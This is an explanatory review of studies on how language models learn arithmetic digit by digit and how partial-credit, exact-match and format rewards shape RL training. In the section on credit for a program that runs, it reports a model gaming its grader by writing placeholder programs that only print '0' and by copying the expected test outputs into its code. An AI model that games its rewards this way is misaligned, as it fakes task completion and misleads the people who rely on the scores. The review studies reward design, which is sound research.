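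To explain the curve, they measured how well a rule could do using only some of the input digits. The method sets the other digits to zero, multiplies, and checks one digit of the result. For 48 × 39 = 1872, keeping only the 8 and 9 gives 72, which has the right last digit. Keeping only the 4 and 3 gives 40 × 30 = 1200, which has the right first digit. The middle digits generally need more of the input. Here, 72 also has the right tens digit, but only because the other two products in that column, 4 × 9 and 8 × 3, add up to 60, which leaves the 7 unchanged. For 49 × 39 = 1911, the same rule gives a tens digit of 8 instead of 1.

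### Easy for a person, hard for a model

The last digit of a product is usually the easiest for a person, since it takes a single entry from the times table. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, found that Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, had more trouble with the last digit than the first. They asked it for 592 × 392, which is 232,064, without written working, and ran it many times with random parts switched off to see how stable each digit was. The versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters both gave the first digit, 2, correctly and confidently, but gave the last digit, 4, in only about 20% of the samples.

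The same gap appeared in other multiplication problems. For pairs of five-digit numbers, the larger Llama 2 gave the right first digit an average probability of 0.86 and the right last digit 0.13. The figures for Mistral-7B, which is better at arithmetic, were 0.99 and 0.22. Each average covers just ten problems, but the gap is too large for the small sample to matter much. The researchers think the models probably round 592 × 392 to 600 × 400, although they did not look inside the models to check.

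The low figure for the last digit doesn't show that Llama 2 cannot multiply 2 by 2, because a model that writes from the left must recognise which digit is last before it can use that fact. In the sixth and last position of the answer to 592 × 392, its most common output was the marker that ends the answer. When the researchers supplied all the earlier digits, the larger Llama 2's probability for the right last digit of five-digit products rose from 0.13 to 0.43. The earlier digits aren't needed to calculate the last one, so they must help in some other way, perhaps by showing where the answer ends. Gambardella and colleagues suggest instead that a model's internal state differs after correct and incorrect digits, and that it tends to continue a wrong answer with more wrong digits.

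Training on the task can change which digits are easy. Deng and colleagues put spaces in the numbers so that each digit was a separate token, and the models they trained got the last digit right over 95% of the time.

The last digit of a sum can be hard to learn, even for a model trained from scratch only on addition. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers from 0 to 999. The models learned the thousands digit of the sum first and the units digit last, even when they had to write the answer from right to left. A large hundreds digit in any one of the numbers is a clue on its own, because it makes a large sum more likely. The units digits give no clue to the last digit of the sum until all four are known, because the missing one can still produce any result. In multiplication, a single units digit is already informative,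 since an even one guarantees an even product. When the same kind of model was trained to multiply a long number by a single digit, it learned the digits of the product from both ends inward.

In the addition task, the model also had to learn the easy digit before it could learn the others. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one, the model's error rate on every lower digit stayed near 90%, the rate for guessing, even after hundreds of thousands of steps. The same happened when they kept the correct answers but left the thousands digit out of the training objective. They suggest that learning the higher digits gives the model information about carries, which makes the lower digits learnable. For example, if the tens column is known to carry 2, its total is between 20 and 29, and a large digit in that column then makes a large result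 digit more likely. So learning an easy part of the answer can help the model learn the full calculation instead of competing with it.

Models get some features right that would hardly occur to a person. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small open models 16,991 multiplications to answer directly. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% of them right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. For example, 48 × 39 is 1872, and an answer of 1852 would fit both patterns because it is 1.1% too low and its tens digit, 5, is odd like the correct 7.

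This would make sense if the model represents odd and even separately from the exact digit, as the two-mark dial described by Kantamneni and Tegmark does. But Bolton and colleagues studied only the outputs, and the effect was much weaker in two other Qwen models (about 68% and 70%) and absent in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B. It also did not go with better arithmetic, since the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B got more answers right than Qwen3.5-2B. Wen and colleagues had found that errors in addition cluster near carry thresholds, but the errors in this study did not.

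### Why ordinary training can stall

Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer model only on questions and answers. It almost never got a whole product right, but it got about 81% of the individual digits right. It learned the two rightmost digits and the leading digit almost at once, then the third digit from the right, but the loss on the other four stopped falling.

To get a middle digit right, a model has to combine input digits from many positions, which the researchers call a long-range dependency. The fourth digit from the right depends on ten of the sixteen products of digits. Everything it needs is contained in the running sum, the quantity in the fourth column of the table for 48 × 39. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at 0, the running sum for column $k$ is

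$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + \left\lfloor \frac{\hat{c}_{k-1}}{10} \right\rfloor$$

where the last term is the carry, which is 0 for the first column. The digit to write is the last digit of $\hat{c}_k$.

The researchers changed one input digit at a time and measured the effect on the scores for each output digit. Some input digits that should have affected the middle of the answer had no effect there in the failed model, but did in the model trained with working that was gradually removed. The successful model's first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions, and its second layer collected the ones needed for each column. The researchers could also read the running sum much more accurately from this model's internal state than from the failed model's.

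They then trained another two-layer model without any written working, but with a second objective. At each digit of the answer, a simple linear readout from two attention heads had to predict the running sum, and its squared error was added to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \cdot \text{average of } (z_k - \hat{c}_k)^2$$

Here $z_k$ is the prediction and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second objective. This model got 99% of the answers right. The failed model had lacked a training signal that led to the full calculation. But this fix is specific to multiplication, and it only works if someone already knows the algorithm well enough to supply the running sums.

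This result also makes the U-shaped curve weaker evidence for Deng and colleagues' conclusion that models learn a hierarchy of shortcuts instead of the multiplication algorithm. The model with the second objective also learned the ends first and worked inward, and it went on to master the middle. The curve shows which digits are hard to learn, and it can appear both in a model that is partway to the full calculation and in one that will never get there.

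Two newer papers question whether training on answers was the obstacle. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained a six-layer transformer on a million four-digit multiplications, again with no written working. It got 1% right when the digits were next to each other and 89% when there was a space between them. Two more runs with spaces reached 80% and 78%. The training objective was the same in both formats.

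A space before each digit may give the model a free position to prepare that digit. To test this, Satariyan and colleagues replaced the model's state at one of these spaces with its state from another multiplication that had the same sum of products in that column but a different carry. For one middle column, the model then wrote the digit that matched the other carry in up to 84% of cases. Most of its remaining errors were in the two middle digits and were off by one. The model's method looks much more like long multiplication than a set of rules for the ends of the answer, and it came from training on answers alone. But they ran the version without spaces only once, deliberately included many examples with several carries, and did not test longer numbers.

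In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026), Wei argues that the long-range dependency comes from writing the digits in a line and processing them with a transformer, not from multiplication itself. Wei arranged the products of binary digits in a grid, where every step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned the step from numbers with two to six binary digits. It then made no errors in tests on numbers with up to 4,096 binary digits, which is strong evidence that it learned an algorithm.

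However, Wei gave this network far more help than an outcome grader would. The grid already contained all the products, and training supplied the correct next state after every step. Even with this help, the transformers that Wei trained on the same grid predicted only single steps perfectly in training. Their accuracy fell to zero when they had to apply the steps repeatedly to numbers longer than those in training.

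## Why can rewarding a partly right answer hold back the right one?

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that partial credit can make the right answer rarer than it was before training when a model gives partly right answers far more often than right ones. For example, giving credit for each correct digit of 48 × 39 can make a model less likely to produce the full answer, 1872.

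### Probability times advantage

Shang and colleagues study a simplified model with one question and a fixed list of possible outputs. Each output $y$ has a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes it. The model's weights form another list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the output's logit, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Training changes the weights in tiny steps, in the direction that raises the average reward fastest.

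In the simplest version, every output has separate features, so a change that raises one output's logit leaves the other logits alone. The logit of output $y$ then grows at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - V\bigr)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the output's probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $V$ the average reward. The part in brackets is the advantage, here without GRPO's division by the spread. The probability is in the formula because an output affects training only as often as the model produces it.

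Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.01 and a partly right answer with probability 0.30. The remaining 0.69 is spread over many wrong answers. The right answer earns 1 and the wrong ones earn 0. The partly right answer earns 0.5 with partial credit and 0 with an exact-match reward. The average reward is therefore 0.16 with partial credit and 0.01 with exact match.

| Output | Probability | Advantage, partial credit | Logit growth, partial credit | Advantage, exact match | Logit growth, exact match |
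|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.0084 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| Partly right | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.102 | −0.01 | −0.003 |

With partial credit, the right answer has a much larger advantage than the partly right answer, but the partly right answer is 30 times as common and its logit grows 12 times as fast. Because probabilities must sum to 1, an output gains probability only if its logit grows faster than the probability-weighted average logit. That average grows at about 0.031, so the right answer loses probability even though its logit is rising. With the exact-match reward, the average falls slightly and the right answer gains probability.

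The two rewards soon produce very different results. If there are so many wrong answers that none of their logits moves much, then by the time the exact-match reward has raised the right answer from 1% to over 90%, partial credit has raised the partly right answer to about 98% and cut the right one to about 0.03%. In this example, the partly right answer's advantage is half the amount by which the wrong answers' total probability exceeds the right answer's. Its logit therefore keeps growing until the right answer is as likely as all the wrong ones together.

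The effect also depends on how much credit the partly right answer earns. Above about 0.014, that answer has a positive advantage, and above about 0.16, the right answer at first loses probability. Credit for matching digits is often well above 0.16. For example, the rounding rule's answer of 62,998 to 34,712 + 28,236 would earn 0.8.

GRPO divides all the advantages for a question by the same number, the spread of the rewards, so with large groups this changes the speed of these movements but not their initial direction.

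### How long the delay can last

Shang and colleagues prove a theorem comparing two training runs that start from the same model. A partly right answer earns a middling reward in the first run and the same low reward as a wrong answer in the second. For any given delay, the first run takes at least that much longer to get close to the maximum average reward if the right answer is rare enough at the start.

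The theorem assumes separate features, one best output, one middling output and a set of equally bad ones. It also assumes that each update uses the exact average over all possible outputs instead of a sample. In the detailed version, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the partly right answer must start with a probability of at least 95% and the right one below about 8 in a million. The example above starts at 30% and 1%, so the theorem doesn't cover it, although the same equations apply.

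The limits are sufficient for the proof, but a delay can occur without them. In a simulation with five outputs, the right answer earned a reward of 1 and started with a probability of 5%, 10% or 15%. The middling answer earned 0.8 and started at 50%, and the other three earned −1. The model still moved towards the middling answer and stalled there, for longer when the right answer started out rarer. The same happened when the researchers updated the model from sampled outputs.

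The model stalls because training depends on differences in reward. Once nearly all outputs earn 0.5, the average is also about 0.5, so few outputs score above or below it and the model barely changes. A GRPO group of 16 outputs that all earn 0.5 has no effect on the model, just like a group that all earn 0. This problem is easy to miss early in training, when partial credit produces more variation in reward than rewarding only fully right answers does, because the variation doesn't collapse until later.

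"Arbitrarily long" refers to the difference between the two training times, and the proof guarantees much less about their ratio. If $p$ is the starting probability of the right answer, the guaranteed minimum time with the middling reward grows like $p^{-14/13}$, while the maximum time without it grows like $p^{-1}$. Making the right answer a thousand times rarer raises the guaranteed ratio by a factor of only about 1.7. The example suggests that the real delay can be much longer than this guarantee, but the theorem doesn't establish by how much.

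The "errors" in the paper's title are differences between the reward used in training and the true value of an output. If a partly right answer is worth 0.5, giving it nothing is an error, but one that can speed up learning. If only right answers have value, giving partial credit is an error that can slow learning down. A wrong reward has little effect over a limited period of training if the model almost never produces the output, and it usually has little effect if it is still below the average reward.

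### Stepping stone or trap

Real outputs share features. A response that adds column by column but forgets one carry shares most of its steps with a fully correct response, so an update that favours one will probably also favour the other. The simplified model represents this by the overlap between the two outputs' feature vectors, which is positive if raising one output's logit also raises the other's, and negative if it lowers the other's. The growth rate of an output's logit then has an extra term for every other output, equal to the other output's probability times its advantage times the overlap between the two.

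In the example, let both feature vectors have length 1 and let $s$ be their overlap. With partial credit, the right answer's logit grows at a rate of $0.0084 + 0.102s$.

| Overlap $s$ | Growth of the right answer's logit, partial credit | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.0426 | 0.0114 |
| 0 | 0.0084 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.0594 | 0.0084 |

With an overlap of 0.5, partial credit starts out about seven times as effective as the exact-match reward. The right answer gains probability from the beginning if the overlap is more than about 0.23. But once the average reward rises above the partly right answer's reward, the partly right answer's advantage turns negative, and the overlap then pushes the right answer's probability down.

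Shang and colleagues prove that a negative overlap lengthens the delay, and that from some starting points the model never gets past the middling reward, even though weights exist that would make the right answer almost certain. Their result for a positive overlap assumes that the right answer's vector is longer than the partly right answer's, and that the overlap exceeds the shorter vector's squared length. Under those conditions, partial credit does not cause the long delay. If the overlap is higher still, refusing partial credit can permanently keep the right answer less likely than the partly right one.

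For arithmetic, this suggests that the effect of rewarding a partly right answer depends on how the model produced it. 62,998 and 62,948 differ in only one digit, but their overlap depends on the method behind each answer. Rewarding a column addition with one slip could help the model learn the right method. The rounding rule probably has much less in common with that method, so rewarding its correct digits is more likely to hold the model back. The theorem does not test this interpretation, and a grader that sees only the digits cannot tell the two cases apart.

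### Two instructions at once

To test whether the problem occurs in a real language model, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with GRPO. They added the same two instructions to each of 4,000 ordinary prompts and sampled 96 responses per prompt. One grader gave 0.5 for each instruction a response followed, which averages two pass/fail scores. The other gave 1 if the response followed both instructions and 0 otherwise, which multiplies them.

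In one pair of instructions, the response had to start with a verb, and each word had to start with the next letter of the alphabet. The model was initially much better at one instruction than the other. With partial credit, it learned only the easier one. With the exact-match reward, it learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. The outcome varied even when the researchers fixed the random seed, because it depended on whether enough fully correct responses appeared during training.

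Another pair of instructions required the response to contain exactly 13 numbers and put each word on a new line. The model was about equally good at following the two instructions at the start, and both graders worked well. Two other small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, showed the same contrast with different pairs.

Two more pairs in the paper's appendix do not fit this pattern. Qwen3-1.7B again started out much better at one instruction than the other, but it quickly learned both with partial credit. The exact-match reward worked for one of these pairs and failed for the other. It often failed when the model almost never followed both instructions at the start. So the initial gap between the two instructions does not by itself predict which grader will do better. The overlap of features might explain the difference, but the researchers did not measure it in Qwen.

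They also tried several pairs and reported those they considered representative, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how often partial credit causes a stall. It does show that both outcomes occur in a real model with the usual training method.

A broader test of the theory gave weaker results. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 learned judges, then checked whether a judge's accuracy predicted how much the model improved. Accuracy is usually measured by how often a judge ranks the better response first. Their revised measure did not penalise wrong rankings in which all the worse responses scored below the model's average, since the theory implies that such responses do not become more likely. The revised measure usually predicted improvement better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

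### When every sample is wrong

The main argument for partial credit is that an exact-match reward provides no signal when every sample in a group is wrong. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) gives the probability that a group of $N$ samples contains both successes and failures, when each succeeds with probability $p$:

$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$$

In a group of 16 samples, the chance of getting both successes and failures is about 15% if the model succeeds 1% of the time and 1.6% if it succeeds 0.1% of the time. This chance is highest when the model succeeds half the time.

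*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a run on mathematics problems in which 70% of the training steps had no gradient. Easy questions, where every sample is right, also contribute to that figure. The paper recommends partial credit. It compares the exact-match reward to a cliff and partial credit to a ramp, where answers score a little more as they get closer to the right one.

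Partial credit only helps if it leads the model toward the right answer, and credit for correct digits may not. For 48 × 39, the rule about multiples of 9 makes an exact answer much more likely, but a grader that counts correct digits gives no extra reward for following the rule. Credit for closeness has a similar weakness. *CADENCE* (2026) gives wrong numerical answers more credit the smaller their relative error, which raised the share of samples with some reward from about 49% to 55%. The rounding rule's 62,998 is off by less than 0.1%, so it would probably score almost as well on closeness as the right answer.

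The best evidence on partial credit comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs in a made-up language for sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model solved none of the tasks in 128 attempts at each, and training with an exact-match reward made no progress. They then rewarded the share of tests that each program passed. The partial score rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test.

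They got much better results by using partial credit only as a warm-up. After they switched to the exact-match reward, the model still passed all tests less than 1% of the time for about 450 steps. Its success rate then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The warm-up had made complete solutions common enough for the exact-match reward to work. On a harder set of tasks, partial credit didn't make complete solutions common enough, and the model never solved a task.

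This result supports partial credit, but it also fits the worry that partial credit can stall learning, because the model mastered the tasks only after the partial credit stopped. Sun and colleagues did not test whether the plateau came from the mechanism that Shang and colleagues describe. The plateau could also have occurred because passing a few more tests required different programs from passing them all. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) also found faster early learning with partial credit, but no higher final performance, in a comparison on ordinary programming tasks.

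The theorem and the argument about missing rewards conflict most when the right answer is extremely rare. The theorem guarantees the longest delay from partial credit in that case, but it uses exact updates, which include every possible output, even one with a probability of one in a million. With 16 samples per group, such an answer would appear in about one group in 62,500. The theorem therefore leaves out the problem partial credit is meant to solve, which is that sampling may almost never produce a right answer to reward. An exact-match reward seems better when right answers are uncommon but still appear regularly. If they almost never appear, some partial credit may be necessary at first, though the trainer must then decide when to stop giving it.

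### Do shortcuts win because they are simpler?

Exact-match rewards give no credit for partly right answers, but they still give full credit when a shortcut gets the whole answer right. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to prove in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* that outcome grading favours shortcuts in this case.

They divide each question into a reasoning feature $C$, which is the logical structure needed to derive the answer, a shortcut feature $S$, which correlates with the right answer only in the training data, and irrelevant noise. They assume that, on the training questions, $C$ doesn't help predict the reward once $S$ is known. They also assume that $S$ is much easier to learn than $C$, where a feature's difficulty is the smallest number of examples a randomly initialised model would need to learn it. From these assumptions they conclude that training is biased towards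 a model whose internal representation contains only $S$.

This result depends mostly on the assumption that shortcuts are easier to learn, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. When two solutions earn the same reward, the proof assumes that training favours the easier one. The formal theorem is weaker than the conclusion, because it establishes only that a solution based on the shortcut exists.

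That assumption is plausible for some tasks. The small transformers that Bai and colleagues trained on multiplication learned the digits at the ends of the product almost at once and never learned the middle ones. It is less convincing for addition with written steps, because column addition needs only a small table and a carry, while a bag of heuristics needs many separate rules. Difficulty for a randomly initialised model is also the wrong measure when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model, which may already have learned the algorithm.

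The assumption about the training questions is also restrictive. It holds for the rounding rule on the worksheet with convenient endings, but on sums with mixed endings, column addition gets more reward than rounding and the theorem no longer applies.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also derive a lower limit on a model's average loss on off-distribution questions:

$$\text{loss} \geq (1 - \eta)\,\delta$$

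Here $\eta$ is the share of questions on which the shortcut still works, and $\delta$ is a lower bound on the average loss on the rest. For the rounding rule on mixed endings, $\eta$ is 0.69. If the model breaks ties at random, it gets about 84% of the remaining questions wrong, so its minimum error rate is 0.31 × 0.84, or about 26%. Training on a million more sums with the convenient endings would not change that minimum.

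However, the bound assumes a model that already relies entirely on the shortcut, so it is not evidence that training produces such a model. The formal definition of $\eta$ is also flawed because it groups together all questions that need the same reasoning. This would put every addition in one group, whether or not the rounding rule works on it.

The paper's experiment compares outcome and process grading in three models. Each model attempted 472 mathematics problems in their normal form and again with a changed rule, such as doing addition before multiplication. With outcome grading, Qwen2.5-7B got 79% of the normal problems and 44% of the changed ones right. With process grading, it got 81% and 73%. The other two models showed smaller differences in the same direction.

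These differences are large, but they do not show that outcome grading caused the weakness. The comparison leaves out the models before reward training, and they may have been just as bad at following changed rules. The supposed shortcut is also the standard order of operations, a correct general method for normal problems. A model that uses it after being told not to is failing to follow instructions, which is quite different from using a rule that happens to work on the training questions.

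The equation from Shang and colleagues offers another explanation of how a shortcut can win, even if it isn't simpler than the algorithm. Suppose each method is a single output with separate features, and a model uses the algorithm 5% of the time and the shortcut 30% of the time. Both earn 1 on a question, while everything else earns 0. Both have an advantage of 0.65, but the shortcut's logit grows at 0.195 and the algorithm's at 0.0325. The algorithm's rate is below the probability-weighted average of about 0.060, so it loses probability despite earning the full reward. If the starting frequencies were swapped, the shortcut would lose probability instead.

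## What happened when graders gave credit for part of the answer or for its format?

In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) trained one open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the same questions with different graders, so the effects of the rewards can be compared. They used two puzzles that a short algorithm can solve.

In activity scheduling, the model gets a table of activities with start and end times and has to choose as many as possible without any overlaps. The algorithm sorts the activities by end time and goes down the list, taking each one that doesn't overlap with the last one taken. Here is an example from the paper, already sorted:

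| Activity | Start | End | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 04:48 | 06:14 | Take |
| 1 | 06:09 | 07:24 | Skip |
| 2 | 07:13 | 08:23 | Take |
| 3 | 07:29 | 09:28 | Skip |
| 4 | 08:24 | 10:18 | Take |

The model has to report both the sequence, 5, 2, 4, and the number of activities, 3.

In the second puzzle, the longest increasing subsequence, each numbered row contains one value. The model has to pick as many rows as possible, from top to bottom, so that each value picked is larger than the one picked before it. For the values 797, 476, 335, 452 and 606, the answer is rows 3, 4 and 5, with a length of 3. One algorithm finds the length of the longest rising sequence that ends at each row, which gives 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, and then traces the longest one back.

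Every puzzle had 5 to 16 rows and exactly one best sequence. The test puzzles had row counts that did not appear in training, so they were slightly off-distribution. Half of the prompts included a hint describing the algorithm, but it made no significant difference.

The researchers compared five rewards:

| Reward | What earns credit | Puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | The right number | Both |
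| Answer and format | 0.9 for the right number, 0.1 for the required format | Increasing subsequence |
| Exact sequence | The whole sequence | Both |
| Prefix | The share of the sequence that is right before the first mistake, minus 0.1 for a wrong length | Both |
| Sorting | A list of all activities in order of end time | Scheduling |

Training used GRPO with eight outputs per question. Testing used the most common answer among 256 outputs per question.

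### The right length with the wrong rows

With the answer-only reward on the increasing-subsequence puzzle, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after a few updates and gave only a short final answer. It got the length right more often than before training but found the right sequence less often. Without a reward for the sequence, the majority vote gave the right length in 58% of the test puzzles and the right sequence in about 8%.

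The length is much easier to guess than the sequence. Five different values have 44 orderings with a single longest rising sequence, and in 27 of them that sequence has length 3. A model that always answers 3 therefore gets 61% of five-row puzzles right without looking at the values, while picking three rows at random finds the right sequence about 6% of the time. A fixed guess does worse on longer tables, where more lengths are possible, but rough clues such as how often the values rise can improve the guess.

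Alam and Rastogi looked for such clues by fitting a separate statistical model that predicted the language model's answers from features of the table. These features explained none of the variation in the untrained model's answers and 74% of it after answer-only training. They see this as a sign that training amplified heuristics. The evidence is weak because the features included the results of approximate search methods, which often come close to the true length, so a model that always gave the right length would be predictable too. The features also explained 78% of the variation after training with the exact-sequence reward, although that model found far more of the right sequences.

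The small format bonus kept the responses long, so they still looked like reasoning, but it did not improve the model's sequences for the puzzle. Nearly all the responses now contained Python code, up from 35% before training, but the model did not work through the code to get its answer.

Answer-only training raised the majority vote's accuracy on scheduling from 24% to 68% for the number of activities and from 0.4% to 34% for the sequence, even though the grader never checked the sequence. The same reward on the same model improved the underlying solution in this puzzle but not in the other, possibly because the model often began its scheduling answers with a sorted list without being told to, which gave training the start of a useful procedure to reinforce. The researchers did not test this explanation.

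### Credit for a correct beginning

Rewarding the sequence helped in both puzzles, and partial credit did about as well as exact match. The table shows the majority vote's accuracy.

| Reward | Scheduling, number | Scheduling, sequence | Subsequence, length | Subsequence, sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sequence reward | 68% | 34% | 58% | 8% |
| Exact sequence | 74% | 72% | 63% | 42% |
| Prefix | 75% | 71% | 70% | 40% |

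When the correct schedule is [5, 2, 4], the prefix reward is 0.67 for [5, 2, 3] and 0.57 for [5, 2]. It is zero for [1, 2, 4] because the first choice is wrong.

This result is evidence against the general claim that partial credit teaches shortcuts. The prefix reward probably worked well for scheduling because the model had to list activities in order of end time, which is also the order in which the algorithm chooses them. An answer with a correct beginning may therefore come from a correct procedure that went wrong later. Rewarding that answer would then also strengthen the steps that lead to a fully correct one, which is the condition under which partial credit can help in Shang and colleagues' theory. This explanation fits the other puzzle less well, because the prefix reward worked there too, even though the algorithm has to process the whole table before it can identify the first row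 of the sequence.

Alam and Rastogi did not test credit for correct digits in arithmetic, and their result may not carry over to it. For 48 × 39, a random pick from the 80 candidates with a plausible size and the right last digit scores 0.56 on average when each correct digit counts. Prefix credit would lower that to about 0.29, because the last digit would count only if every digit before it was also correct. But the first digit would still earn 0.25 every time, and a rough estimate is enough to get it. In scheduling, by contrast, the model has to find the activity that ends first to earn anything.

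### Credit for the first step alone

The sorting reward caused the worst failure. Accuracy fell to nearly 0% for both the number and the sequence, even though sorting by end time is a real step of the scheduling algorithm. The model gave the sorted list as its answer without removing the activities that overlapped.

The prefix reward reaches its maximum only when the whole schedule is right. The sorting reward reaches its maximum for the list 5, 1, 2, 3, 4, whatever schedule follows, so it did not reward the rest of the task. When Alam and Rastogi gave equal weight to the number, the sequence and the sorting, accuracy returned to its level under the sequence reward. The sorting credit did not raise accuracy further, or even improve sorting on the test puzzles. Training on sorting first also made it harder for the model to learn from the answer-only reward.

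The models trained with sequence rewards rarely sorted correctly either. They wrote a fully correct sorted list in only about 2% of cases, but their majority vote found the right schedule in more than 70% of the puzzles. The researchers conclude that the sorted list does not reliably determine the schedule.

That seems right for the list as a whole, but the 2% figure probably overstates the mismatch. A mistake in the order of two activities that the algorithm would skip anyway doesn't change the schedule. With the exact-sequence reward, the longest stretch in the correct order covered about half of the table on average. The researchers also counted a response as wrong if their program could not find a complete sorted list in it. The models may have followed a rough version of the algorithm, but the test can't distinguish this from a heuristic that only imitates the algorithm's first step.

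### Credit for a program that runs

In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) saw a model exploit partial credit in a more practical task. They trained Qwen3-4B to solve competition problems in Lua, a programming language with much less public code than Python. They usually gave a reward of 1 if a program's output was right on every test and 0 otherwise. In two further runs, they also gave 0.2 to programs that finished without an error but gave a wrong output.

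Reward from partial credit rose faster than reward from correct programs. The model often labeled its answer a "draft" and then wrote a program that ignored the problem, such as one that only printed "0".

Printing "0" can be the better choice under this reward. Suppose a serious attempt passes every test with probability $p$ and fails to finish properly with probability $c$. Its expected reward is

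$$p + 0.2\,(1 - p - c)$$

A program that prints "0" earns a reward of 0.2 almost every time. A serious attempt earns more on average only if $p$, its chance of being correct, is greater than $c/4$, where $c$ is its chance of failing to finish properly. A model that solves 11% of problems therefore earns more by printing "0" if more than 44% of its serious attempts fail to finish properly. If only fully correct programs earn a reward, printing "0" normally earns nothing, so a serious attempt with even a small chance of success earns more on average.

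The table shows the share of problems solved, without any partial credit.

| Model | Held-out Codeforces problems | LiveCodeBench problems |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Not reported | 11.0% |
| Reward for fully correct programs only | 24.8% | 23.0% |
| With partial credit, first run | 13.3% | 18.6% |
| With partial credit, second run | 15.6% | 20.2% |

The two models trained with partial credit still did much better than the untrained one on LiveCodeBench, so the shortcut did not stop them from learning. Their disadvantage on that benchmark is uncertain, because two other runs with the usual reward and the same main settings scored 19.9% and 21.6%, which overlaps with the partial-credit results. The gap on the Codeforces problems is much larger and harder to explain as chance, though that set has only 105 problems.

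Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried giving credit to programs that passed only the tests shown in the prompt. The model then earned reward by copying the expected outputs into its program. Sun and colleagues had more success giving credit for the share of tests passed, at least as a warm-up. A program that solves some of the hidden cases is much stronger evidence of progress than one that merely runs.

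### Credit for being close

Some researchers still reward nearly right numbers. Chawla, Salvi and Baidya (2026), in *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school word problems. An exact answer earned 4.0 points, and a wrong answer within 10% of the correct value earned 1.5. A model could earn up to 3.5 more for using the required tags and writing enough calculation steps, whether or not those steps were correct.

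| Response | Points for the answer | Points for format and steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, full format | 4.0 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| Within 10%, full format | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Right, no tags or visible steps | 4.0 | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| Further off, full format | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

A well-presented answer that is wrong but close therefore scores higher than a correct answer without any working. For example, rounding 48 × 39 to 50 × 40 gives 2000, which is 6.8% too high and would earn the 1.5 points.

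The effect of a near miss also depends on the other outputs in its GRPO group. Chawla and colleagues used groups of four. If all four outputs have the full format, one is within 10% and the other three are further off, the near miss has an advantage of +1.73. A fully right answer in its place would have the same advantage, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. If the group instead contains one right answer, one near miss and two answers further off, the right answer gets +1.61 and the near miss only +0.08.

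Giving a near miss a lower mark than a right answer discourages estimation only when the group also contains a right answer. On hard questions, right answers are rare, so training may push the model strongly towards estimating.

The paper does not show whether giving credit for near misses held the models back, because it compares ways of weighting tokens and uses the same reward throughout. With standard GRPO, the larger model scored 84.6% both before and after training, and the smaller one went from 65.2% to 66.0%. We would need a run without the near-miss credit to find out whether it had an effect.

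Another experiment suggests that a finer scale can be worse than a simple right-or-wrong reward. In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models to judge which of two responses is better. The models were less accurate when rewarded for predicting the strength of the preference on a scale from −3 to 3 than when rewarded only for the right choice. The researchers think the model concentrated on predicting exact values instead of identifying the better response. Judging responses differs greatly from arithmetic, but the problem is similar because the reward included information about preference strength, which the test didn't measure.

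### Credit for the format

Training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 grade-school word problems with a reward only for using the requested answer tags raised compliance from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Most of the drop in accuracy came in the first 20 steps, after which accuracy was 0.060 and compliance was 0.967.

This shows that a model can lose an ability that the reward doesn't measure, but it doesn't show that every format reward has this effect. When the reward was weighted 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for format, the same model improved at both. Format compliance rose from 0.390 to 0.838 and accuracy from 0.258 to 0.325. With a reward for accuracy alone, accuracy reached a similar 0.335, but compliance fell to 0.062. Each reward was tested in only one run, on just 50 problems, so the small differences in accuracy mean little, though the collapse under the format-only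 reward is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

In *MEM1*, Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) found that penalizing format errors can also do harm when the reward includes correct answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer two questions at a time by searching Wikipedia over several turns. After each turn, the model had to write a short internal summary of what it had learned. Each correct answer earned one point. In a second version, using the wrong tags also ended the turn and subtracted a point.

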